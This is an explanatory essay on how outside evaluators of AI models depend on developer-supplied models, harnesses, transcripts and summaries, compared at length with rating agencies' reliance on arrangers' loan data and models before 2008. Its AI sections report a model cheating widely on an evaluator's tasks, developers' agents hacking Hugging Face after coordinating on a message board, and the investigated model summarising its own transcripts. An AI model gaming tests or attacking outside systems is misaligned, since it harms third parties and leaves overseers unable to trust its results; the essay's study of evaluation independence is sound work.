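# Risks of AI evaluators relying on developer-supplied tools and summaries

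## What do outside evaluators of AI models receive from developers?

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test or review by an organisation that did not build the model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own frontier models (the most capable of the day) and also invite outsiders to test them. Governments, customers and the public can seldom examine an unreleased model, so they rely to some extent on the outsiders' findings. But outside evaluators usually work with material from the developer, including the model itself and often test software, records and documents. Credit rating agencies worked in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, when they graded mortgage securities using data from the banks assembling those securities.

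### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. SecureBio tests models for biological risks, using tools that include a question set called the Virology Capabilities Test. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, known in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the department's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and reports that its staff have been answering informally to the White House, which raises a concern about independence from politicians more than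 from developers.

Much of outside evaluators' work is capability testing, which measures what a model can do, such as finding security flaws or planning laboratory work. They also run safeguard tests, in which they try to get past the protections a developer has put around a model. Sometimes they review a risk report instead of running tests. In these reports, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Evaluators may also investigate after something has gone wrong.

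A developer can have practical reasons to ask outside evaluators for a review rather than a new test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such case. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this training, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to criticise its methods and results instead, and it changed the procedure in response. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this kind of confirmation from work in which the evaluator challenges the same safety claim with its own methods. Confirmation leaves the evaluator more dependent on the developer, because the evaluator is reviewing the developer's procedure.

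### What comes from the developer

The model version is the one input that only the developer can supply before release. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, the state of the model at the end of training, and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Both came through an API, a remote connection for sending and receiving text. An evaluator using an API cannot directly confirm which version it is testing. The evaluator can rerun its tests and compare the results once the model is public, but by then the developer has already decided to release it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls such text-only access black-box access, as opposed to white-box access to the model's internal workings, and reports that evaluators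 often get only the former. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, although some dangers arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally.

A model by itself only produces text. To test it as an agent, someone has to build a harness, the software around the model that provides prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic during a test. The harness is a large part of elicitation, the effort to draw out the strongest performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can produce. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Evaluators can also use their own harness. METR has one built on ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. But an evaluator cannot easily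 know whether its own harness elicits as much from the model as the developer's would.

Test items are the tasks or questions, together with the rules for scoring them. An evaluator can write these as well, but to replicate a developer's result it needs the same prompts and scoring. METR used its own items to test GPT-5.6 Sol but still relied partly on OpenAI's numbers. It ran the model on its own suite of software tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond what the suite can measure. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none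 of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

An evaluator could check such scores by running the benchmarks again, but often lacks the time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers sometimes have days instead of weeks, and that several may share a single connection with a usage cap. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

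Evaluators most need a developer's records when they are investigating what a model did inside the company. The basic record is the transcript, which shows a model's actions during one run and, where the developer shares it, its written reasoning (often called the chain of thought). In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records they received. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 that matched a simple search for agents using the message board on which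 they had coordinated the attack. The investigators could ask for more, and got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Evaluators cannot replace records like these, but they can check them against one another. This team traced a sample of messages back to the transcripts, though both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

Developers also give evaluators documents, such as risk reports, policies and answers to questionnaires, which are less direct evidence of what happened. Evaluators can find flaws in the reasoning of these documents. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The underlying facts are harder to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies heavily on unpublished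 evidence that Anthropic summarised, such as an internal staff survey on model use. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but an evaluator without such access can check only whether the argument follows from the summary.

An attestation is a developer's statement of fact that the evaluator accepts without checking. OpenAI attested that the Hugging Face transcripts were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of redaction, which is some reassurance but does not verify the statement. Evaluators can sometimes work out for themselves information that a developer says it cannot feasibly provide. OpenAI told the team that it could not feasibly reconstruct the times of individual agent actions with the time and computing available, but the team built a method during its second visit that recovered approximate times.

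A developer may also supply the model that reads the evidence. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and worked largely from its summaries, using free credit from OpenAI that the team estimates at about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. An evaluator could in principle use another company's model, or run an open one on its own machines, if it could pay for the computing and the developer let confidential records leave its control. It can also check summaries against the original transcripts, a few at a time.

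The terms of the work determine what an evaluator may examine and publish. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the dates under investigation, agreed to seven questions (including one added at its request) and kept the right to redact non-public information. The contract extracts OpenAI has published require assessors to get written approval before they publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under an informal understanding that OpenAI's review was about confidentiality, and it changed none of its conclusions because of that review. But it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. An evaluator can't set these terms alone, but it can negotiate them, decline the work, or publish the terms so that readers can judge for themselves.

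### Ratings, pools and tranches

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or security is to repay, given as a grade from AAA down. Analysts rate a company's bond by studying the company. They used a different method for mortgage-backed securities, because each security was a share in thousands of loans.

A bank, called the arranger, pooled the loans and designed securities to be repaid from the pool. These securities are called structured products, and their layers are called tranches. Suppose a pool holds $100 million of mortgages, with a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million, and a senior tranche of $80 million. If borrowers default and the pool loses $12 million, the bottom tranche loses all $5 million, the middle one loses $7 million, and the senior one loses nothing. Senior investors lose money only when losses pass $20 million. The $20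 million in the lower tranches is the senior tranche's credit enhancement, and it is how a pool of risky loans could produce a large AAA security.

*Ratings in structured finance* (2008), a report by the Committee on the Global Financial System, a central bankers' group, explains that a tranche's rating is a judgement of whether the economy will deteriorate so far that losses in the pool exceed the cushion protecting that tranche. Pooling mortgages evens out the bad luck of single households but leaves the investor exposed to anything that affects all of them together, above all a fall in house prices. The rating therefore depended on a quantitative model and a forecast. In January 2007 the rating agencies expected house prices across the United States to stay flat through the downturn, but a year later they expected a fall of 20%.

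Investors bought the tranches from the issuer, a legal entity that paid the agency to rate them. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. The arranger dealt with the agency on the issuer's behalf and sent it the loan tape, a data file describing each mortgage in the pool.

### Why compare the two, and where they differ

In both AI evaluation and credit rating, people who cannot inspect something themselves rely on an outsider's judgement, and the party with the most to gain from a good result supplies much of the information the outsider sees. This dependence does not fully explain the ratings failure. The Committee on the Global Financial System blamed an underestimate of the housing downturn, models built on too little historical data, and a failure to allow for differences between the lenders who had made the loans. Only the last of these bears directly on what the agencies knew about particular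 loans. The Committee left the agencies' conflicts of interest to other inquiries.

Unlike credit rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate, many AI evaluators take no fee from the companies they assess. Donations pay for most of METR's work, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it does use large amounts of free model access from them. The government institutes have public budgets. These evaluators still need access, which a developer can withhold as easily as an issuer could withhold a fee. Some evaluators also accept payment. OpenAI offers it to all its outside assessors, never contingent on the result, and only some decline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of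 the month. Auditors paid by the developer would be much closer to the issuer-pays model.

The other difference is that financial regulation made ratings decisive for important buyers of mortgage securities, although no general rule forbade selling unrated ones. US money-market funds, for example, could hold only highly rated debt, and bank capital rules let banks hold less capital against better-rated holdings. Investors also wrote rating requirements into their own mandates. As a result, a large structured product practically needed a good rating to sell.

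Going by published accounts of the current rules, AI evaluators have no comparable position in law. California enacted two auditing laws in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and, from 2029, bar unregistered people from conducting certain audits. These laws regulate auditors but do not require models to pass an audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access. The US federal testing framework is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government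 had not published it. The auditor pledges are also voluntary.

When OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6, only users the White House had approved could use it, according to the commentator thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. A government can evidently delay a model's general release without any statute that mentions evaluators, though approving users is different from requiring an evaluator's approval of the model.

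## How did rating agencies come to rely on loan data they did not check?

The facts about each loan passed through several firms before a rating agency graded the mortgage security, and most of those firms earned more if the deal went ahead. Any of them could have checked the information it received. Senator Richard Shelby warned at an April 2008 hearing that a rating is "only as good as the information on which it is based" (Senate Banking Committee, *Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets*, 2010).

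### From the lender to the rating

The lender took the borrower's application, gathered documents such as a house appraisal, and decided whether to make the loan. It knew more about the borrower than any later firm did, so it was best placed to verify the facts. But a lender that planned to sell the loan would bear little of the loss if the borrower stopped paying. Some loans were also based on income that the borrower had merely stated. The Committee on the Global Financial System suspects that some thinly capitalised lenders exploited the agencies' published criteria by letting borrowers misstate their income, the source of their down payment, the value of the house or whether they would live in it.

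The arranger bought loans from one or a few lenders and assembled them into a pool. The loan tape summarized each loan in a row of data, including the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the type of occupancy. The arranger could pay a specialist firm to compare a sample of these rows with the paper files. The lender also gave the arranger representations and warranties, which were contractual promises that the loans were as described, and generally had to buy back any that were not. These promises had value only while the lender could pay, and the arranger typically invoked them after a loan had failed.

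The arranger then sent the tape to the agency, which ran the figures through its model, estimated how much the pool might lose, and worked out how large a cushion the senior tranche needed for an AAA rating. The agency could do all this without opening a loan file. If the tape listed a speculator's rental property as the owner's home, the model treated it as one.

Investors came last, and they used ratings partly to avoid repeating this work. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, without investment-grade ratings each investor would have had to do its own due diligence (investigating the assets before buying).

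Bond insurers had once been more sceptical participants in the market, because they guaranteed payments to investors and lost their own money when a pool failed. The Committee considers their willingness to refuse a deal an important check on lenders. Nearly all subprime mortgage securities carried such insurance until 1997, and about half did from then until 2003. From 2004 the main buyers were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), in this case structured products built from tranches of other structured products. Their demand pushed yields so low that the insurers and specialist property investors dropped out, and the CDOs did not investigate lenders to the same extent. Even sophisticated banks that analysed CDOs themselves seem to have relied on the agencies to assess the mortgage securities inside them.

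### Why the agencies did not check

Rating agencies had no obligation to verify loan data or to insist that issuers do so. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reported this in July 2008 after a ten-month examination of Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). They also noted that all three agencies had publicly disclosed that they did not verify the data (SEC, 2008).

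An investor who read the agencies' disclosures could have learned that an AAA rating was a judgement about the pool as the arranger had described it. The Committee thinks many investors probably read far more into ratings than the agencies had claimed.

Workload was another reason. The number and complexity of deals had grown substantially since 2002, and the SEC's examiners found that none of the three agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities or CDOs. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that when the agencies were short of staff, "they often cut corners". Investors interviewed by central banks for the Committee made the same complaint. They had some sympathy, because investment banks kept hiring away analysts the agencies had trained, but they also pointed to the agencies' high profit margins. With those margins, the agencies could presumably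 have hired more people or turned down some deals.

Rating agencies had little financial reason to check the loan data. The *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* report argues that accurate ratings might have discouraged investors, slowed the flow of deals and so reduced the agencies' profits. It also found that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending standards and poor-quality loans in the years before the crisis. The agencies may not have known which loan records were wrong, but some of their analysts had good reason to distrust the data in general.

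Fitch showed that checking was possible, but only after the market had collapsed. Its analysts examined 45 loans that should have carried a low risk of default. According to *Fraud and incompetence led to subprime crisis, Fitch says*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, they found the appearance of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file, although poor underwriting was more common than outright deception. The loans were apparently picked because they had gone bad early, and the sample was too small to give a rate for the whole market, but it shows that an agency could find problems in the files that it had not found in the loan tapes. Fitch said that its future ratings would involve more direct examination of loans.

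### What the sampling firm found

Clayton Holdings, the largest of the firms that arrangers hired to review loans, did examine loan files. In *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, Beal (2010) described the process to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. The client, usually a bank considering a purchase, chose a sample of generally 10% to 20% of the pool. It might choose loans at random or pick ones that worried it, and it generally did not tell Clayton which method it had used. (By contrast, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew how OpenAI had selected their first transcripts.) Clayton's underwriters compared the tape with each file in the sample and checked the loan against the law, the lender's own guidelines and the client's tolerances.

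Clayton's reviewers graded a loan 1 if it met the guidelines, 2 if it missed them but had compensating strengths, and 3 if it missed them without enough to compensate. The lender could respond to a grade of 3 by supplying a missing document or an explanation, or the client could waive the problem and take the loan anyway. The client and lender usually settled the purchase without Clayton, which generally did not learn which loans the client had bought.

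From the start of 2006 to the middle of 2007, Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans. HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says* (2010) reports that 54% met the guidelines, 18% passed because of compensating strengths, and 28% failed. HuffPost reported that 255,802 loans failed and that clients waived 100,653 of them, or 39%.

HousingWire overstates the problem when it calls the 46% of loans that did not get the top grade "bad loans". Beal warned that a grade of 3 did not mean a loan would go bad. A borrower with a credit score of 640 under a guideline of 650 counted as an exception, and so did a file with no appraisal in it. A top grade did not mean a loan was sound, either. Clayton measured loans against the lender's guidelines, so a reckless loan from a lender with reckless guidelines could get a 1. Clayton was hired to check the loan files,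 but it did not confirm that the documents in them were authentic.

The loans outside the sample probably mattered more than the waivers, which have had most of the attention. At Clayton's average rates, a sample of 100 loans from a pool of 1,000 would contain 28 that fail, of which the client would waive 11 and reject 17. If the other 900 loans resemble the sample, about 252 of them would also fail, but nobody reviews them. The remaining pool would have 983 loans, of which about 263, or 27%, fall short of the guidelines. That share would have been 28% without any review, and still about 26% if the client had refused every waiver. This arithmetic overstates the problem where clients deliberately sampled the worst loans, and Beal noted that a poor result sometimes led a client to negotiate a larger sample. But HuffPost put the typical sample at only 10%, falling to 5% at the height of the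 boom.

The client could still use the review's findings to negotiate a lower price or stronger promises from the lender. Such negotiation took place before the securities existed and did not help the investors who would buy them. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted the analyst Joshua Rosner, who thought it looked like fraud if banks had used the reports to pay less for loans without telling investors.

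It is less clear whether the agencies saw Clayton's results. The reports belonged to the client, and Beal said that Clayton did not know of any that reached investors or rating agencies as part of a deal. Keith Johnson, who became Clayton's president in May 2006, testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that he had taken the company's data to all three large agencies and that they had turned it down. Both accounts can be true, because the agencies could have refused a general offer of data without receiving the report on a particular pool.

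Johnson's story can't explain the ratings of 2005 and 2006. Naked Capitalism's *Rating Agencies, the Subprime Blame Game and Fishy FCIC Testimony* (2010) points out that he did not approach Moody's until 2007, and that subprime lending had more or less stopped by that May. The refusals still suggest that the agencies had little interest in such evidence. The better explanation for the earlier ratings is that the reports went to the arrangers, and the agencies did not insist on seeing them before giving a rating.

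### How wrong the data were

Clayton's grades measured how well loans met guidelines. Researchers needed a second source for the same facts to find out how often the figures given to investors were false. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found false information about the borrower's housing equity (the share of the house's value that the borrower owned) in 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted at a rate 70% higher than similar loans without the false information.

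According to the working-paper version, they compared what sellers had disclosed about each mortgage with records that a credit bureau had matched to the same loan. They looked for investment properties that the seller had described as the borrower's own home, and for second mortgages that the seller had left out. Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and has a disclosed mortgage of $160,000. The borrower appears to have $40,000 of equity. If there is also an undisclosed second mortgage of $40,000, the borrower has no equity and loses much less by walking away.

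About one loan in ten had one of these two problems, and the researchers thought matching errors were unlikely to explain them. They concluded that the misreporting probably happened late in the chain, at the firms passing the loans along. If so, even a lender that checked its borrowers carefully could not have guaranteed that the data reaching the agencies were accurate. All the reputable sellers they studied had the problem. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), the earlier version of the paper, also found that the misreporting was largely unrelated to top managers' incentives or the quality of a firm's risk management, so an agency could not have avoided it by choosing its arrangers well.

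The credit bureau's records described the loans as they were at the time of sale, so a comparison like this may have been possible before the rating, without opening any files. AI evaluators rarely have a second source of information like this about what a model did inside the company that built it.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, found a much higher figure. They also looked for unreported second mortgages and misstated occupancy, and added a third sign, an appraisal well above a statistical estimate of the house's value. Nearly half of the loans they examined had at least one of the three signs, and those loans were roughly 50% more likely to become seriously delinquent. The third sign is weaker evidence than the other two, since an appraiser who has walked through a house can honestly disagree with a statistical estimate. Still, the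 higher delinquency suggests that the three signs together identified real problems.

The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) argued in reply to the working paper that any deception had little or no effect on what investors bought, and so probably did not play a significant part in the crisis. Piskorski and his co-authors had found no sign that the prices of new securities allowed for the misreporting. That finding is equally consistent with investors who did not know about the misreporting and investors who would not have cared. The objection is serious for the claim that false disclosures caused the crisis, but it has less force against the narrower point that the agencies' calculations started from wrong figures.

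A tape could also mislead even when it was entirely accurate. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. Lenders know things about borrowers that never appear on a tape, such as how secure a job is. When lenders kept their loans, they used this knowledge, so a borrower who got a loan with a credit score of 620 was usually one the lender had other reasons to trust. As lenders sold more of their loans, only the reported figures affected the price they received, so they paid less attention to the rest. Borrowers who got loans with scores of 620 became riskier as a group, although their rows on the tape looked the same.

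A statistical model fitted to the older loans therefore predicted too few defaults among the newer ones. Its errors were largest for the borrowers whose unreported information mattered most. To fix this, the agency would have needed to notice that lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. Checking every row against its loan file would not have helped, because the rows were correct.

### What a small error does to the senior tranche

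A simple example shows why errors in the data mattered so much for the safest securities. Take a pool of 100 equal loans, and suppose that each default costs the full value of the loan and that the senior tranche loses money only if more than 12 loans default. Suppose also that the loans are independent, so that one default makes no other more likely. If each loan defaults with probability $p$, the chance of a senior loss is

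$$P(X>12)=\sum_{k=13}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}.$$

If the reported default rate of 5% is correct, the senior tranche has a 0.15% chance of a loss, or about 1 in 680. If the true rate is 8%, the chance is 5.6%, or about 1 in 18. A default rate 1.6 times as high makes a loss 38 times as likely because the tranche loses money only when defaults run far above 5%, which happens much more often when the average is 8%.

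The misreporting that researchers measured would explain only part of a rise from 5% to 8%. If one loan in ten defaults 70% more often than expected from its data, the pool's default rate rises from 5% to 5.35%, and the chance of a senior loss nearly doubles, to 0.26%. If nearly half of the loans default roughly 50% more often, as in Griffin and Maturana's figures, the default rate rises to about 6.2% and the chance of a senior loss to 0.9%, six times the original. Reaching 8% would take something more, such as the change in borrowers that Rajan and his colleagues describe.

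But mortgage defaults are not independent, because a fall in house prices affects many loans at once. Suppose that nine times out of ten prices hold up and 4% of loans default, and that one time in ten prices fall and 14% default. The average is still 5%. Now suppose the data understate both rates by the same proportion as before, so the true rates are 6.4% and 22.4%, with an average of 8%.

| Chance that the senior tranche loses money | Reported data (5% average) | True data (8% average) | Increase |
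|---|---|---|---|
| Independent loans | 0.15% | 5.6% | 38 times |
| Loans that share the housing market | 6.6% | 11.0% | 1.7 times |

Correlation makes the tranche much riskier to begin with, so the same data error now multiplies the risk by much less. The table suggests that checking the data still mattered, as did modelling the housing market correctly. An agency that assumed independence and used the reported data would have put the risk at 0.15% when it was really 11%, about 75 times higher. Correcting only the data would have raised its estimate to 5.6%, and correcting only the correlation would have raised it to 6.6%. In this example, either correction would have been enough to show that the tranche was not safe.

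The two mistakes were connected. The Committee says that because the agencies did not notice falling lending standards early enough, they underestimated both the level of defaults and their correlation. A pool might hold loans to thousands of borrowers in many states, but at most a few lenders had made them, so one lender's carelessness could affect a large part of the pool at once. The agencies' July 2007 downgrades of subprime securities were concentrated in those issued by four firms.

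## How did arrangers use and shape the models behind the ratings?

The rating agencies built the main credit models and gave them to the arrangers, contrary to the common complaint that the agencies graded securities with the issuers' own models. But arrangers ran a second set of calculations that each rating also depended on. The best evidence on both points concerns CDOs rather than the mortgage securities underneath them.

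### Who ran what

S&P rated CDOs using a program called CDO Evaluator, Moody's used CDO ROM, and Fitch used VECTOR. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, explain that the people who designed CDOs had free access to this software and therefore often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, describe S&P's version. The program gave each asset in the pool a probability of default based on its class, rating and maturity, assumed a correlation between each pair of assets, and simulated the pool many times. The result was a scenario default rate (SDR), the level of defaults a tranche had to survive to earn its rating. If $L$ is the share of the pool that defaults, and $D$ is the default rate of corporate bonds with the desired rating and a similar maturity, the SDR is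 the lowest rate for which

$$P(L>\mathrm{SDR})\le D.$$

$D$ was about 0.14% for AAA over seven years. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made mostly of corporate loans. The median AAA tranche in their sample had to withstand defaults on 41% of its pool.

Whether a tranche could survive that many defaults depended on the deal's payment rules, such as who got paid first and what happened to surplus interest. The arranger worked this out with a cash-flow model. The arranger might run 64 scenarios, combining four patterns of default timing, four of interest rates and four of recovery rates, and find the highest level of defaults the tranche could withstand in each. The lowest of the 64 results was the break-even default rate, and the tranche qualified if this exceeded the SDR. In June 2006 S&P relaxed the rule for AAA and used the 5th percentile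 of the results instead of the lowest, so an arranger could disregard roughly the three worst scenarios.

The complaint about issuers' models fits the cash-flow analysis best, but only partly, because the agencies often specified the scenarios and offered free tools for this step too. An arranger could still have raised the break-even rate by misreading its own payment rules or interpreting them generously, and it is unclear how often the agencies re-ran the simulations.

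The cash-flow model is the closer parallel to a developer-supplied harness in AI evaluation, because the party being assessed runs part of the test. CDO Evaluator was more like a public benchmark, which a developer can run privately as often as it likes before an evaluator arrives.

A committee at the agency made the final decision and could depart from the calculations. Before that, the agency and the arranger might argue over assumptions, and an arranger that was still unhappy could pay a small fee and try another agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that much bargaining was necessary for CLOs, because arrangers had already learned most of what they needed to know from the software.

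### Designing a pool to pass

CDO Evaluator's "excess collateral" output was the percentage of the assets that an arranger could remove, or had to add, for the deal to have just enough support at a given rating. An arranger could keep changing the pool or the tranche sizes and rerunning the program until the largest possible senior tranche just passed.

Designing a product to meet a published standard is fine if the standard covers the risks that matter. It becomes a problem when the model omits a risk and the assets with that risk pay more interest.

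Suppose an arranger is choosing 100 bonds of equal size, each with a rating that implies a 5% chance of default, and a bond that defaults loses its full value. The agency's model assumes that defaults are independent and allows an AAA rating if the senior tranche has at most a 0.2% chance of losing money. The chance of a loss is 0.43% with a cushion of 11 bonds and 0.15% with 12, so the arranger picks 12 and sells the other 88% of the pool as AAA.

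Suppose that some of the available bonds depend on house prices, like the mortgages in the earlier example. Of these bonds, 4% default when prices hold up, and 14% default in the one case in ten when prices fall. Their average default rate is still 5%, so they have the same rating as the ordinary bonds, but they pay more interest because their losses happen at the same time. The arranger can swap them for ordinary bonds without changing the model's result.

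| Share of the pool that depends on house prices | Chance of a senior loss in the agency's model | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Half | 0.15% | 1.6% |
| All | 0.15% | 6.6% |

By looking for the highest-paying bonds that still pass, the arranger will end up choosing ones that carry the risk the model leaves out, even if it doesn't know about the flaw.

Real pools were concentrated in housing debt. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined CDOs made from asset-backed securities and issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, 70% of the assets were securities backed by home mortgages or home equity loans, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs that depended on housing. About three quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, studied 735 such CDOs and attributed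 their poor performance mainly to low-quality housing assets from 2006 and 2007.

One would expect this concentration if arrangers were designing pools around the models, but it doesn't prove that they were. Lenders were making enormous numbers of mortgages in those years, and those mortgages needed buyers. The CLO data also suggest that arrangers did not always go right up to the limit. The median AAA tranche had a break-even rate of 48.5%, comfortably above the required rate of about 41%. For BBB tranches, the two figures were 28.2% and 26.2%. Arrangers seem to have worked closest to the limit on lower-rated tranches, where buyers were harder to find. Benmelech and Dlugosz think investors' liking for familiar structures also helps explain why the deals looked so alike.

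Shared models also made it likely that thousands of deals would fail together if a model was flawed. Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA. The downgrades were also unusually large, averaging 4.7 notches (steps on the rating scale) in 2007 and 5.8 in 2008, compared with 2.5 in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz argue that issuers compounded any mistake in a rating model by designing many similar CDOs with it. Their counts cannot separate this effect from the effects of falling house prices or the false loan data used in the mortgage ratings.

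### How much depended on the correlation

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, show that dividing a pool of assets into tranches amplifies errors in estimating the assets' risk. They argue that most of the resulting securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of how likely the assets were to default and how likely they were to default together.

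A standard formula for large pools gives a sense of the problem. It assumes that one common factor, such as the state of the economy, links all the assets. If each asset defaults with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{SDR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-D)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take loans with a 20% chance of default over seven years and the AAA limit of $D=0.14\%$. With a correlation of 0.05, the senior tranche must survive defaults on 43% of the pool. With a correlation of 0.15, it must survive 63%. If investors recover 40% of the value of each defaulted loan, the largest safe tranche shrinks from 74% of the pool to 62%.

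Those two correlations are plausible. From December 2005, S&P used 0.15 for two companies in the same sector and 0.05 for companies in different sectors. Before that, it used 0.30 and zero, so an arranger could make loans count as fully independent by choosing borrowers from different industries, even though a recession would hurt all of them. Nobody could have measured these correlations precisely, because severe downturns are rare and the products were new.

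Some common causes of default cannot be observed directly. *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing* estimates that ignoring one such hidden factor makes the AAA tranche 5.4% larger than it should be.

### When the rating departed from the model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in the published version of their paper, found that AAA tranches were usually larger than the models allowed, so tuning to the models does not fully explain their size. They obtained data from one of the three big agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued between January 1997 and December 2007. Of these, 393 were CLOs, 373 were CDOs of asset-backed securities, and the rest held corporate bonds or tranches of other CDOs.

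For each deal, Griffin and Tang subtracted the agency's scenario default rate (SDR) for AAA from the whole pool and treated the remainder as the largest AAA tranche the model would justify. In the 2009 version of the paper, 63.4% of the average pool qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 75.5% of it AAA. They call this 12.1-percentage-point difference an adjustment. It was positive for 84% of the deals and reached 18.2 points in 2007. The deals that did worst under the model received the largest adjustments, so the AAA share was similar across very different pools.

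The agencies had said they considered factors outside their models, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the variation. They then followed the deals until July 2009, when only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings were intact. Deals with larger adjustments did worse, though they should have held up better if the adjustments had reflected real strengths. With the full set of controls, the results imply that an adjustment 10 points larger was associated with about 21% higher odds of a more severe downgrade.

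Griffin and Tang conclude that the adjustments came from outside both the credit model and the cash-flow model. If they are right, much of the inflation came from the agency's own discretion rather than from the software it gave arrangers or the models arrangers ran.

The 12.1-point figure may be wrong, though. Benmelech and Dlugosz describe S&P's SDR as the share of assets that default, which is more than the share of money lost, because investors usually recover something from a defaulted loan. If the agency in Griffin and Tang's data used the same definition, the model justified larger AAA tranches than they calculated. The last column below shows the tranche sizes it would have justified with a 40% recovery.

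| CDOs, grouped by the AAA share the model allowed | Model's AAA share, as calculated | Actual AAA share | Model's share with 40% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% | 66% |
| All | 63.4% | 75.5% | 78% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% | 91% |

A simple allowance for recoveries would account for most of the gap in the lowest fifth and, on average, would be larger than the gap. It would also explain why deals with low model shares got the largest adjustments. The allowance would have entered through the cash-flow model, which the arranger ran.

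In reply, Griffin and Tang treat the SDR as a rate of loss, and their own simulation, which did assume 40% recovery, justified an average AAA share of 58%, fairly close to the agency's 63%. They also had break-even rates from the cash-flow analysis for 408 of the deals. If strong cash-flow results were the reason for larger adjustments, the deals with those adjustments should have had wider margins between the break-even rate and the SDR, but they did not. However, enlarging the AAA tranche thins its cushion and lowers its break-even rate, so an arranger that used a good cash-flow result to make the tranche bigger would also have left a narrow margin. The downgrades don't settle the matter either, because tranches that counted on generous recoveries would also have suffered in a crash.

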